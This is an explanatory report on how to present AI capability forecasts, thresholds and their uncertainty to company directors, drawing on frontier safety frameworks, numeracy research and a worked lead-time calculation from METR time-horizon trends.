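# Presenting AI capability forecasts and their uncertainty to company directors

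## What a board decides from a capability forecast

A capability forecast predicts what a future artificial intelligence (AI) model will be able to do, and by when. Companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use these forecasts to prepare for the dangers of new abilities. An ability that makes a model more useful can also make it more harmful. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Safeguards take time to build, so a company that waits for an ability to appear before starting on them will be late. The board has to decide from the forecast how much to spend on safeguards and whether to slow development.

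Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated are very uncertain. OpenAI has predicted that models might be able to do this within 18 months. Christiano (2026), who was joining the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, gave his own view alongside that prediction in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writing that full automation "could easily take anywhere from several months to several years". With a range that wide, directors can't just plan backwards from a date, as they could with "18 months", and have to ask what would happen if full automation took only several months.

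### Evaluations, thresholds and the time horizon

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, evaluators might place a model in a practice computer network and count how often it breaks into a protected machine without help. These tests can underestimate what a model is able to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools and prompting can draw out more. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

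A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the company has said it will require stronger safeguards. The deadline for those safeguards depends on the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold cannot be released until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At "Critical", the highest threshold, the safeguards must work while the model is still in development. For cyberattacks, "Critical" covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved. If a board expects a model to reach "Critical" and counts the months to its planned release, it will overstate the time it has to put safeguards in place.

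Some thresholds are hard to define precisely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for the automation of AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Because an expectation is enough, a forecast can itself trigger the threshold. Anthropic adds that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how fast models are improving and still give the board different dates for crossing one.

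The time horizon is a common measure of improvement in AI capability. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however quickly the model works. Forecasters can extrapolate the trend in time horizons, but someone still has to argue which time horizon corresponds to which danger.

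### What directors can do with the forecast

The National Research Council's *Uncertainty in Decision Making* (2006), a study of how people use weather forecasts, starts from the fact that people want forecasts to help them make decisions. Often the decision is yes or no, such as whether to send out snowploughs or order an evacuation, with some threshold for action. Directors of an AI company face a few such decisions.

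Directors can release money for safeguards, including staff, security, and the computing power that monitoring uses. The sums are large enough to come before a board. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Directors can delay or permit training and release. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it made such pauses, and held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. Managers usually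 decide first. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. That committee can also delay a release, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

Directors can also ask independent experts to test the model or review the company's reasoning. According to Anthropic's list of policy changes, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its shareholders, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports since April 2026.

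All of these decisions depend on two quantities. Lead time is the time from now until the company expects a model to cross the capability threshold. Preparation time is the time the company needs to get the required safeguards working. Spending more can shorten preparation time, and pausing training lengthens lead time, at least for the company's own models. An outside check can show that the company's estimate of either one was wrong.

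A capability forecast partly describes the company's own plan, which the board can change. A lead time means little to directors unless they know which training schedule the forecaster assumed.

### The chance of being late

Suppose rain is on the way and a roofer who has opened a roof needs four hours to close it. The forecaster looks up the last 20 days with similar weather and notes how long the rain took to arrive on each.

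| Time until rain | Days out of 20 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 3 to 4 hours | 2 | 4 |
| 4 to 5 hours | 4 | 8 |
| 5 to 6 hours | 2 | 10 |
| 6 to 7 hours | 3 | 13 |
| 7 to 9 hours | 3 | 16 |
| 9 to 12 hours | 2 | 18 |
| Over 12 hours | 2 | 20 |

This table is a probability distribution, a list of the possible outcomes with the chance of each. The median is six hours, because the rain came sooner on ten days and later on the other ten. The mode, the most likely value, lies between four and five hours, because more cases fall in that hour than in any other. The 80% interval runs from three to twelve hours, because the rain arrived within that range on 16 of the 20 days, earlier on two and later on two.

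To work out the chance of a soaked house, a roofer has to compare the whole distribution with the length of the job. Rain came within four hours on four of the 20 days, so a four-hour job has a 20% chance of ending in a soaked house. A roofer who hears only the median will think he has two hours to spare. If the job takes five hours, the chance rises to 40%, even though the weather forecast has not changed.

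A board's safeguards will be late if the capability arrives before they are ready. Suppose the safeguards take nine months to prepare, and two forecasts both give a median of 12 months until the capability arrives. The first forecast has an 80% interval of 10 to 14.4 months, and the second has one of 4 to 36 months. If both follow a lognormal curve (a lopsided curve with a long tail towards late dates), the chance of being late is about 2% under the first forecast and about 37% under the second. Directors shown only the median would not see this difference.

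Preparation time is uncertain too, since engineering projects overrun. Suppose that nine months is the median, with an 80% interval of 6 to 13.5 months, and that delays to the safeguards are unrelated to the pace of the models. The chance of being late then rises from 2% to about 20% under the narrow forecast, but only from 37% to 38% under the wide one. A company with a narrow forecast for its models and a vague plan for its safeguards may therefore gain more from working on the plan than on the forecast.

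The level of risk a board should accept depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If a tarpaulin costs a roofer $200 and a soaked house costs him $5,000, the tarpaulin is worth buying whenever the chance of rain before he finishes exceeds 200/5,000, or 4%. A board cannot calculate its threshold this precisely, because there is no agreed price for a large cyberattack or an engineered disease. It could instead decide in advance what chance of acting too late it will tolerate, and ask at each meeting whether the company is above that limit.

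Directors need a probability even when the stakes are very high, unless they would stop training at any credible chance of harm. The National Research Council found that some transport agencies preferred a plain forecast of rain or no rain, because they would treat the roads at any chance of precipitation. AI companies do not seem to be in that position, because stopping puts them at a disadvantage to competitors. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful to set the pace. Under such a policy, being late does not automatically lead to a halt, so directors need to know how large each risk is in order to weigh one against another.

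The National Research Council also reported that clients of one private weather company asked for the worst case, the forecaster's best guess, and how confident the forecaster was. Many preferred three bands, with 10% of the probability at each end and 80% in the middle, to a full curve. This is weak evidence, since it is one company's account of its own customers, who could check a forecast against the actual weather within days. Still, what they asked for fits a board's needs fairly well. For lead time, the worst case is the early end of the range, and the middle band is the 80% interval.

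### Who receives such forecasts now

The most explicit duty to forecast is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, though the European Union's AI Act behind it is binding law. A company that signs the Code must write a safety framework with risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. Under Measure 1.1, the company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. These estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", but the word "may" doesn't require either, so a company could probably still give a single date. It would have to justify that date, including the underlying assumptions and uncertainties.

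Other parts of the Code give signatories some reason to take the estimate seriously. Signatories act when a risk is unacceptable or when they can reasonably foresee that it soon will be. They add a safety margin to allow for capability gains after the assessment and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Once a model is on the market, they use best efforts to gather information relevant to the timelines, and they reassess the framework at least every 12 months.

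Under the Code, the framework's intended reader is the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, which gets unredacted access within five business days of the framework's confirmation. Measure 1.1 doesn't specify whether directors see the estimates. Under Measure 8.1, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories assign responsibility for systemic risk, including its oversight, at every level of the organisation. A board would be an obvious place for that oversight. The public gets less detail than the AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its European document, describes the tiers in its risk assessment chapter but gives no dates for reaching them.

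In the United States, by contrast, the emphasis is on boards and hardly at all on forecasts. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page text. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditors and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. These reports cover whether present controls work, and none of the four layers, as Business Standard describes them, calls for a forecast of what later models will do. According to CNA's *US administration officials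 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies aim to have the committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

Company rules come closer to bringing forecasts before directors, though none does so explicitly. OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had a team forecast risks and report regularly to the internal advisory group so that the company could plan ahead. OpenAI has since promised its board committee regular reports on technical assessments of "current and future models", which might include forecasts or might cover only each new model as it arrives. These rules may change again, since Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. At Anthropic, the April 2026 change that let the Trust request outside reviews also entitled it to regular briefings. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board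 and the Trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to existing risk.

There seem to be no published board pages on capability forecasts, though companies may well keep them confidential. The nearest thing to a template is METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document from an organisation that evaluates AI models. For each risk, it lists the tiers, the safeguards each tier requires, and an estimate of when the company may reach the higher tiers. The Code's Measure 1.1 calls for the same items. It does not call for an estimate of how long the safeguards will take to build, which a director needs to work out the chance that they will be late.

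## How well directors read probabilities and charts

To use a forecast, a director has to understand a statement such as "a 37% chance that the safeguards will be late" and read the chart beside it. Numeracy is the ability to understand and use probabilities, percentages and ratios. Graph literacy is the ability to get information from a chart, from reading a single point to judging what the pattern implies. No published study seems to have tested company directors' numeracy, so most claims about it are inferences from people in similar positions. The best evidence on how board members read charts comes from hospital boards.

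### Numeracy tests and Members of Parliament

Isaac Lipkus and colleagues published one of the most widely used numeracy tests in 2001. One question asks how many people out of 100, and out of 1,000, would catch a disease if the chance of catching it is 10%. The answers are 10 and 100. *Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012) reports that about a fifth of the well-educated adults who first took the test failed questions about the size of a risk. The test is still too easy to show who is good with numbers and who is very good, and most students at one American university got more than 80% of it right.

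Cokely and colleagues wrote the harder Berlin Numeracy Test for educated people. One question describes a town of 1,000 people. Its choir has 500 members, 100 of them men, and the other 500 residents include 300 men. What is the probability that a man picked at random sings in the choir? The answer is 100 out of 400 men, or 25%. Someone who divides by the 500 choir members instead gets 20%. The 300 people in Berlin who tried the questions, mostly students and graduates, averaged 41% on the four-question paper version and 89% on the Lipkus test. The Berlin scores were the best predictor of how well people understood everyday risks, including those in weather forecasts. The test takes about three minutes, so a company could easily give it to directors who agree to take it.

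British Members of Parliament (MPs) are probably the closest group to directors that anyone has tested, since they too oversee technical work without necessarily having a technical background. In 2011 the polling company Ipsos MORI asked 97 MPs for the probability of two heads from two spins of a coin, which is 25%. Masters reports in *Behind the numbers* that 40% got it right. When the Royal Statistical Society asked 101 MPs a similar question ten years later, 52% did. With samples this small, the true change could be anything from a fall of one percentage point to a gain of 24. The most common wrong answer was 50%, which 45% of MPs gave in 2011 and 32% in the later survey, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*.

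MPs still did much better than the public. Only one in four of 2,001 British adults answered correctly in the Royal Statistical Society's *Heads or tails?* (2022). Directors might do better than MPs, because many have run companies or managed large budgets, but that is a guess.

The later survey of MPs had two more questions. Given five rolls of a die (1, 3, 4, 1 and 6), 64% of the MPs correctly gave the mean as 3 and 63% gave the mode as 1. The last question was about a virus test that gives a false positive to one healthy person in 1,000. MPs had to say how likely someone who tested positive was to have the virus. Only 16% correctly answered that they did not have enough information.

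### What low numeracy changes

The virus question is hard because it leaves out how common the virus is. Suppose 10,000 people take the test and it catches every infection. If only one of them has the virus, the test will flag that person and about ten healthy people, so a positive result means roughly a 9% chance of infection. If 1,000 of them have it, the chance is about 99%. A company that tells its board that an evaluation "gives a false alarm only once in 1,000 runs" also leaves out how common the thing it tests for is, so directors can't tell from that figure how seriously to take an alarm.

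Neglecting the denominator means looking at a count without asking for the total. A director who reads that "three models failed the test" needs to know whether the company tested four models or 400. Researchers can also use the wrong denominator. *Considering Chance in Quality and Safety Performance Measures* (Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues, 2017) counted 88 charts that showed how far results might vary by chance in the board papers of 30 English hospital trusts. The abstract gives this as 6% of all 1,488 charts in the papers, but the researchers had checked only the 589 charts about quality and safety, and 88 is 15% of those.

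Less numerate readers also tend to be more influenced by how a fact is worded, an effect called framing. "A 63% chance that the safeguards will be ready in time" is the same forecast as "a 37% chance that they will be late", but a reader has to do a subtraction to see it. Someone who doesn't may feel reassured by one wording and alarmed by the other. Cokely and colleagues cite studies that link numeracy to people's emotional reactions to risk and to the quality of their choices. Those studies cover economic, health and consumer decisions, so the strength of the effect in a boardroom is unknown.

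Readers who can't weigh the numbers in a forecast often rely on the accompanying story instead. A vivid account of one cyberattack may well sway a board more than the percentage printed below it. This matters more for AI capabilities than for sales or staffing, because directors have little experience with AI to check the story against.

### How hospital boards and managers read charts

The median hospital board paper in the English sample had 148 pages and about 40 charts. Some of these were control charts, which plot results over time with a line for the average and an upper and lower limit around it. A result between the limits may be due to chance, while one outside them is worth investigating.

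Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev (2017), in *The use of Control Charts by Laypeople and Hospital Decision-Makers*, tested 47 decision-makers at one English hospital trust, mostly senior doctors and managers. About 70% remembered taking a statistics course. All of them saw a year of monthly figures for patients who waited more than four hours in the emergency department, and about half also saw control limits drawn on the chart.

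| Task | Correct with limits | Correct without limits |
|---|---|---|
| Find the highest month | 100% | 91% |
| Say which month, if any, was beyond chance | 63% | 4% |
| Say whether the chart called for an investigation | 79% | 9% |

The gap between the columns is unsurprising, since without the limits nobody could easily work out what was beyond chance. The 63% is more useful, because it means that over a third of the experienced hospital staff failed to say correctly whether any month was beyond chance, even with the limits on the chart. University students did about as well, at 64%. But when the students had to decide whether to investigate, the limits made no significant difference, while the hospital staff mostly acted on them. Experience of such decisions may have helped the staff, though the researchers also put the question to the two groups differently.

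The only randomised trial with board members seems to be *A randomised controlled trial of league tables and control charts* (2004), by Marshall, Mohammed and Rouse. They showed members of health boards the death rates of several health service providers, either ranked in a league table or plotted on a control chart, and asked which providers they would act on. According to Schmidtke and colleagues, members who saw league tables picked out an average of 0.9, 4.5 and 1.6 providers on three sets of data, compared with 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 for those who saw control charts.

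So the form of a chart can change what a board does. Whether that change is an improvement depends on how many of the extra investigations would have found something. Hospitals can also base their limits on years of similar results, but an AI company has no such record for a capability that no model has yet shown.

### Overconfidence among the numerate

Even finance chiefs, who work with numbers all day, are poor judges of their own uncertainty. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey studied more than 13,300 forecasts that finance chiefs of American companies made over ten years. Each forecast gave a low and a high figure for the stock market's return over the coming year, which together made an 80% interval. The actual return fell inside the interval only 36% of the time. The intervals averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, whereas the middle 80% of past yearly returns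 spans 42.2 points.

The low response rate, usually 5 to 8%, weakens the result. So does the fact that everyone who replied in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, which means one market crash counts as hundreds of misses. But even in the calmest quarters, the executives' intervals contained the actual return only 59% of the time. Ben-David and colleagues cite a similar finding for Japanese chief executives. The executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies' projects.

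Feedback improves calibration somewhat. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed individual finance chiefs over 12 years and found that they widened their forecast intervals after an outcome fell outside them, but the intervals were still far too narrow overall.

Finance chiefs were making forecasts, while directors mostly read forecasts made by someone else. If directors have the same habit, they may see a range of 4 to 36 months and conclude that the forecaster doesn't know the job, or shrink the range in their heads. Nobody appears to have tested this. There is some direct evidence that board members can be overconfident about their own organisations. Duckett's *What information should a hospital board receive about hospital quality?* describes a 2012 survey in Victoria, Australia, in which virtually all the hospital board members who replied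 rated their hospital's care as typical or better. Duckett calls this a mathematical impossibility and blames the poor information managers gave their boards.

Numeracy doesn't stop people from reading a range to suit their wishes. If the danger is forecast to be 4 to 36 months away, a director who wants to release a model can cite the upper end, and one who wants to pause can cite the lower end. Both have read the range correctly, and being more numerate may only help them argue their case better. The chance of being late is harder to use this way because it takes the whole range into account.

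### What directors say they know about AI

*Governance of AI* (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025) reports a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 66% of respondents said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, down from 79% in the previous survey. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) attributes the same figure and wording to McKinsey, so these are probably the same result. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of US public companies, 71% said AI was the board capability most in need of strengthening, according to PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*.

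Directors rate themselves more highly when they compare themselves with others. In BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), a survey of chief executives and board members, 75% of the board members rated their AI knowledge as equal to or better than their peers'. Nearly 40% of the chief executives said their boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy.

Deloitte, PwC and BCG sell advice to companies, so they have a reason to publicise gaps that advice could fill. Their surveys also cover companies in general, and directors of an AI developer may know far more about the technology. More importantly, none of these figures measures numeracy. A director can understand language models very well and still misread an 80% interval, or the reverse.

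### Whether directors "just want a number"

Of the 30 hospital board papers in the English sample, 13 had no chart that showed chance at all. CLAHRC West Midlands, a health research programme, could not tell whether boards had failed to ask for such charts or staff had lacked the software and training to make them. The missing charts are therefore weak evidence that directors "just want a number", a common excuse for leaving out uncertainty.

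The National Health Service later began encouraging hospitals to use control charts and offered short training courses. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024) found in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention* that hospitals used the charts more whether or not their staff had been assigned to training. Boards evidently tolerated charts that show uncertainty, though this doesn't prove that they wanted them.

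Directors say they want better information. OKdiario's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA* reports that 82% of directors in the PwC survey rated the metrics they receive linking AI's results and risks to business performance as fair or poor, or said they received none. They may want more numbers, clearer numbers or ranges. The weather company's clients in the National Research Council's study wanted more than a best guess, but they were not directors.

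No survey seems to have offered directors a choice between a single number and a range, so the claim that they prefer a single number remains untested. It makes some sense, though, because a director who has to vote yes or no may reasonably want one figure, such as the chance of being late, to compare with a limit.

### What the page can assume

A forecaster can probably rely on directors to read a percentage, follow a count such as "4 days in 20" and find the highest point on a line. Words such as "mode" need an explanation, because over a third of MPs could not find the mode of five rolls of a die. About half of the MPs also failed to combine the chances of two coin tosses, so the forecaster, not the directors, should combine the range for lead time with the range for preparation time and print the result. The forecaster should also put a sentence next to each chart on what it means for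 the decision, because even experienced hospital staff often missed what charts showed.

Skill will vary a great deal within one board, which may include both an AI researcher and a former diplomat. The main page has to work for the least numerate director, and the assumptions and calculations can go on a second page for those who want to check them. More numerate directors may need to be told why the range is so wide. Without that explanation, they may trust a narrower range of their own. The forecaster can't assume that everyone has understood just because no one asks questions. A safer check is to ask a few directors, before the meeting, to explain in their own words what the 37% refers to.

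## Turning a capability trend into a lead time with its uncertainty

A short calculation gives the chance that safeguards will be late. In a fictional example, a company's best model has a time horizon of 12 hours. The company has argued that a model with a time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks, could carry out cyberattacks that the company's present safeguards would not stop, so it has set its capability threshold there. Its forecaster expects time horizons to double every four months. Stronger safeguards will take 12 months to build.

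### From doublings to months

Lead time is the number of doublings still to go, multiplied by the time each one takes. Starting from 12 hours, successive doublings give 24, 48, 96 and 192 hours, so the model will pass 160 hours between the third doubling and the fourth. The exact number is the base-2 logarithm of 160/12, written log2(160/12), which is about 3.7. If H is the current time horizon, T the threshold and D the doubling time, the lead time L is:

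L = D × log2(T/H) = 4 × log2(160/12) ≈ 15 months

An error in D changes the lead time L by the same proportion. If D is five months instead of four, L rises from 15 months to almost 19. L is proportionally less sensitive to errors in H or T, because a factor-of-two error in either changes L by only one doubling time, or four months.

H and T must refer to the same success rate. As Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*, time horizons at 80% success are much shorter than those at 50%. A company that measured H at 50% but set T at 80% would think the threshold was closer than it is.

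The formula works only if time horizons grow exponentially, meaning that each doubling takes about as long as the last. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* supports this assumption. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking), and METR has seen no sign of growth slowing.

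Doublings may not all be equally hard, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. The fictional company's model is well past 30 minutes, so its remaining doublings may be about equally hard. But a trend fitted to older models includes the easy doublings between two and 30 minutes, so it may be too fast.

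### Adding the uncertainty

The forecaster doesn't know H or D exactly, so she gives H a 90% interval of 5 to 29 hours and D a 90% interval of 2.5 to 6.4 months.

Her range for H allows for an error of a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the human completion times behind METR's results and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between the people METR timed would move the time horizons by a similar factor, 2.3, either way. Such errors are plausible for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

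Both ends of the range for H are about 1.3 doublings from 12 hours, so the forecaster can use a normal distribution (a bell curve) for log2 H, even though the range is lopsided in hours. METR's published intervals have roughly this shape too. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes with an interval of 170 to 729, which is 0.9 doublings down and 1.2 up. The forecaster uses a lognormal distribution for the doubling time, D, meaning that the logarithm of D follows a bell curve. This keeps D above zero and treats 2.5 months (4 divided by 1.6) and 6.4 months (4 times 1.6) as equally far from the middle.

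She then combines the two ranges by simulation, which a spreadsheet can do:

1. Draw log2 H from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.585, which is log2 12, and a standard deviation of 0.77. The standard deviation is the 1.27 doublings from the middle of the range to either end, divided by 1.645, because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean.
2. Draw the natural logarithm of D from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.386 and a standard deviation of 0.286, and convert it back to months.
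3. Subtract the drawn log2 H from log2 160, which is 7.32, to get the doublings left, and multiply by the drawn D.
4. Repeat many thousands of times and sort the resulting lead times.

Three possible runs look like this:

| Time horizon now | Doublings left | Doubling time | Lead time | Safeguards after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 3 | 3 months | 9 months | Late |
| 10 hours | 4 | 5 months | 20 months | In time |
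| 5 hours | 5 | 2.5 months | 12.5 months | In time, just |

Over many runs, the median lead time is about 15 months, with an 80% interval of about 9 to 23 months. The lead time is under 12 months in about 28% of runs. With 10,000 runs, chance will rarely move that figure by more than one percentage point. The forecaster can also check it without random numbers. For each possible doubling time, she calculates the probability that H is high enough to make the safeguards late, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how likely that doubling time is. This also gives 28%.

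The company would finish the safeguards three months before the median forecast date, but it would still have more than a one-in-four chance of being late. That chance would fall to about 9% if it could finish them in 9 months and rise to about half if the work slipped to 15 months.

Uncertainty about the doubling time, D, adds more to the risk of being late than uncertainty about the current time horizon, H. The chance of being late would be 22% if the forecaster knew H to be exactly 12 hours, and 17% if she instead knew D to be exactly four months. Better tests of the present model would reduce the risk, but most of it would remain.

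The simulation also treats errors in H and D as unrelated, which is probably a little optimistic. Forecasters fit the trend to the same measurements that give the latest time horizon. If the latest measurement is too high, the trend will look too steep and D will be too short. A correlation of −0.5 between these errors would raise the chance of being late from 28% to about 31%.

### How much depends on the choice of trend

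METR's published doubling times differ by more than a factor of two, depending on which models are fitted. Its January 2026 figures give very different lead times for the fictional company. The last column includes the uncertainty in H but not in the doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time | Median lead time | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | 68% |
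| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | 11% |
| Full series, since 2019 | 196 days | 24 months | Under 1% |

Two honest forecasters using the same formula could therefore disagree, with one telling the board that the safeguards will probably be late and the other that they almost certainly won't be. A forecaster who wants a comfortable answer can get one by starting the trend in 2019. The company should choose the period for the trend and write down its reasons before anyone calculates the lead time.

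Recent models are the better guide if the methods for building models have changed, but they give the forecaster fewer and noisier data points. The full series has more data but mixes today's models with much simpler ones. Other published estimates mostly fall in between. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for time horizons at 80% success, and in June Anthropic estimated roughly four months.

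The estimated doubling time depends on the tasks as well as the period. When METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 35% and 57%, and raised that of the newer GPT-5 by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so reflect a slightly different trend. ErnestScribbler kept METR's tasks and varied only how the human times entered the analysis, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

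METR's interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or about 3.5 to 5.3 months. The fictional company's range of 2.5 to 6.4 months is wider because it also has to cover the choice of period. It includes the fastest of the three METR figures, and its upper end is almost exactly the slowest.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on models' ability to help with AI research. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A company that refits its trend with newer models may therefore get a more current but less certain doubling time.

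### If the trend changes

The interval of 9 to 23 months covers only the uncertainty that the forecaster has quantified, so it leaves out the chance that progress will speed up or slow down after the last model in her data.

There is some evidence of a speed-up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published a report on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the fictional company's models sped up this much, its lead time would shrink as follows:

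| Pace compared with the present trend | Doubling time | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3.1 months | 11.5 months |
| 2 times | 2 months | 7.5 months |
| 3 times | 1.3 months | 5 months |

With the pace doubled and the same relative uncertainty about it, the chance of being late rises from 28% to about 92%.

The company shouldn't simply switch to the two-month figure. METR measured the speed-up on an index of benchmark scores, not on time horizons. Its researchers warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the gain, and that the earlier pace might have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't resolve these doubts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. A four-month doubling time fitted to recent models may also already include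 part of the speed-up, in which case halving it would count that part twice.

Whether the speed-up will last depends partly on its cause. METR attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with a lot of uncertainty. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. The pace could drop when money runs short if spending is the cause, but if AI is the cause, better models may speed up work on the next ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's estimate enough weight to forecast that fully automated AI research would probably arrive in 2027.

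Even a specialist's range can look wrong within months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the time horizon would be above 100 hours at the end of the year.

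The new measurement didn't prove Cotra's first range wrong, because METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that with so much noise, the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact. Going from 12 hours to 100 in under 11 months takes a doubling time of about 3.5 months, well inside the fictional company's range. A fairly modest change in the doubling time was enough to make Cotra's forecast look far too low.

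### If the threshold is in the wrong place

The calculation treats 160 hours as exact, but that figure is only the company's judgement of when a model becomes dangerous, and few people could say with confidence whether the true threshold is 80, 160 or 320 hours. At 80 hours, the median lead time drops to 11 months and the chance of being late rises to about 61%. At 320 hours, the median lead time is 19 months and the chance of being late is 9%.

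Cotra gives a reason why a threshold of several weeks might be too high. Teams routinely divide months of work into pieces, even though they can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job. If models could do the same, a model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because splitting up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months, but it could still work for many software projects. The company should therefore ask whether the cyberattack it fears could be divided into many short tasks.

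### If the time horizon does not track the danger

The time horizon may also be the wrong measure. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and their instructions are clear enough for a computer to mark the result. Witkin thinks the tasks are so unrealistic, and the sample of people METR timed is so small and biased, that the results are almost no evidence of what AI will do in the world.

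Naam estimates from company data that AI models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A gap of 33 times is about five doublings. At four months per doubling, that would add 20 months to the fictional company's lead time. However, he extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general capability index, and he adjusted the OpenAI figure for faulty tasks and tools.

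Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because real-world time horizons at 80% success rise more slowly than the benchmark trend. OpenAI's own numbers, at lower success rates, are less clear on whether the gap is growing. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that estimated success on its two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. By October the models did better on the longer tasks than they had on tasks half as long in March. If the tasks were otherwise comparable, the time horizon at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. That fits a four-month doubling time, but also a slower one.

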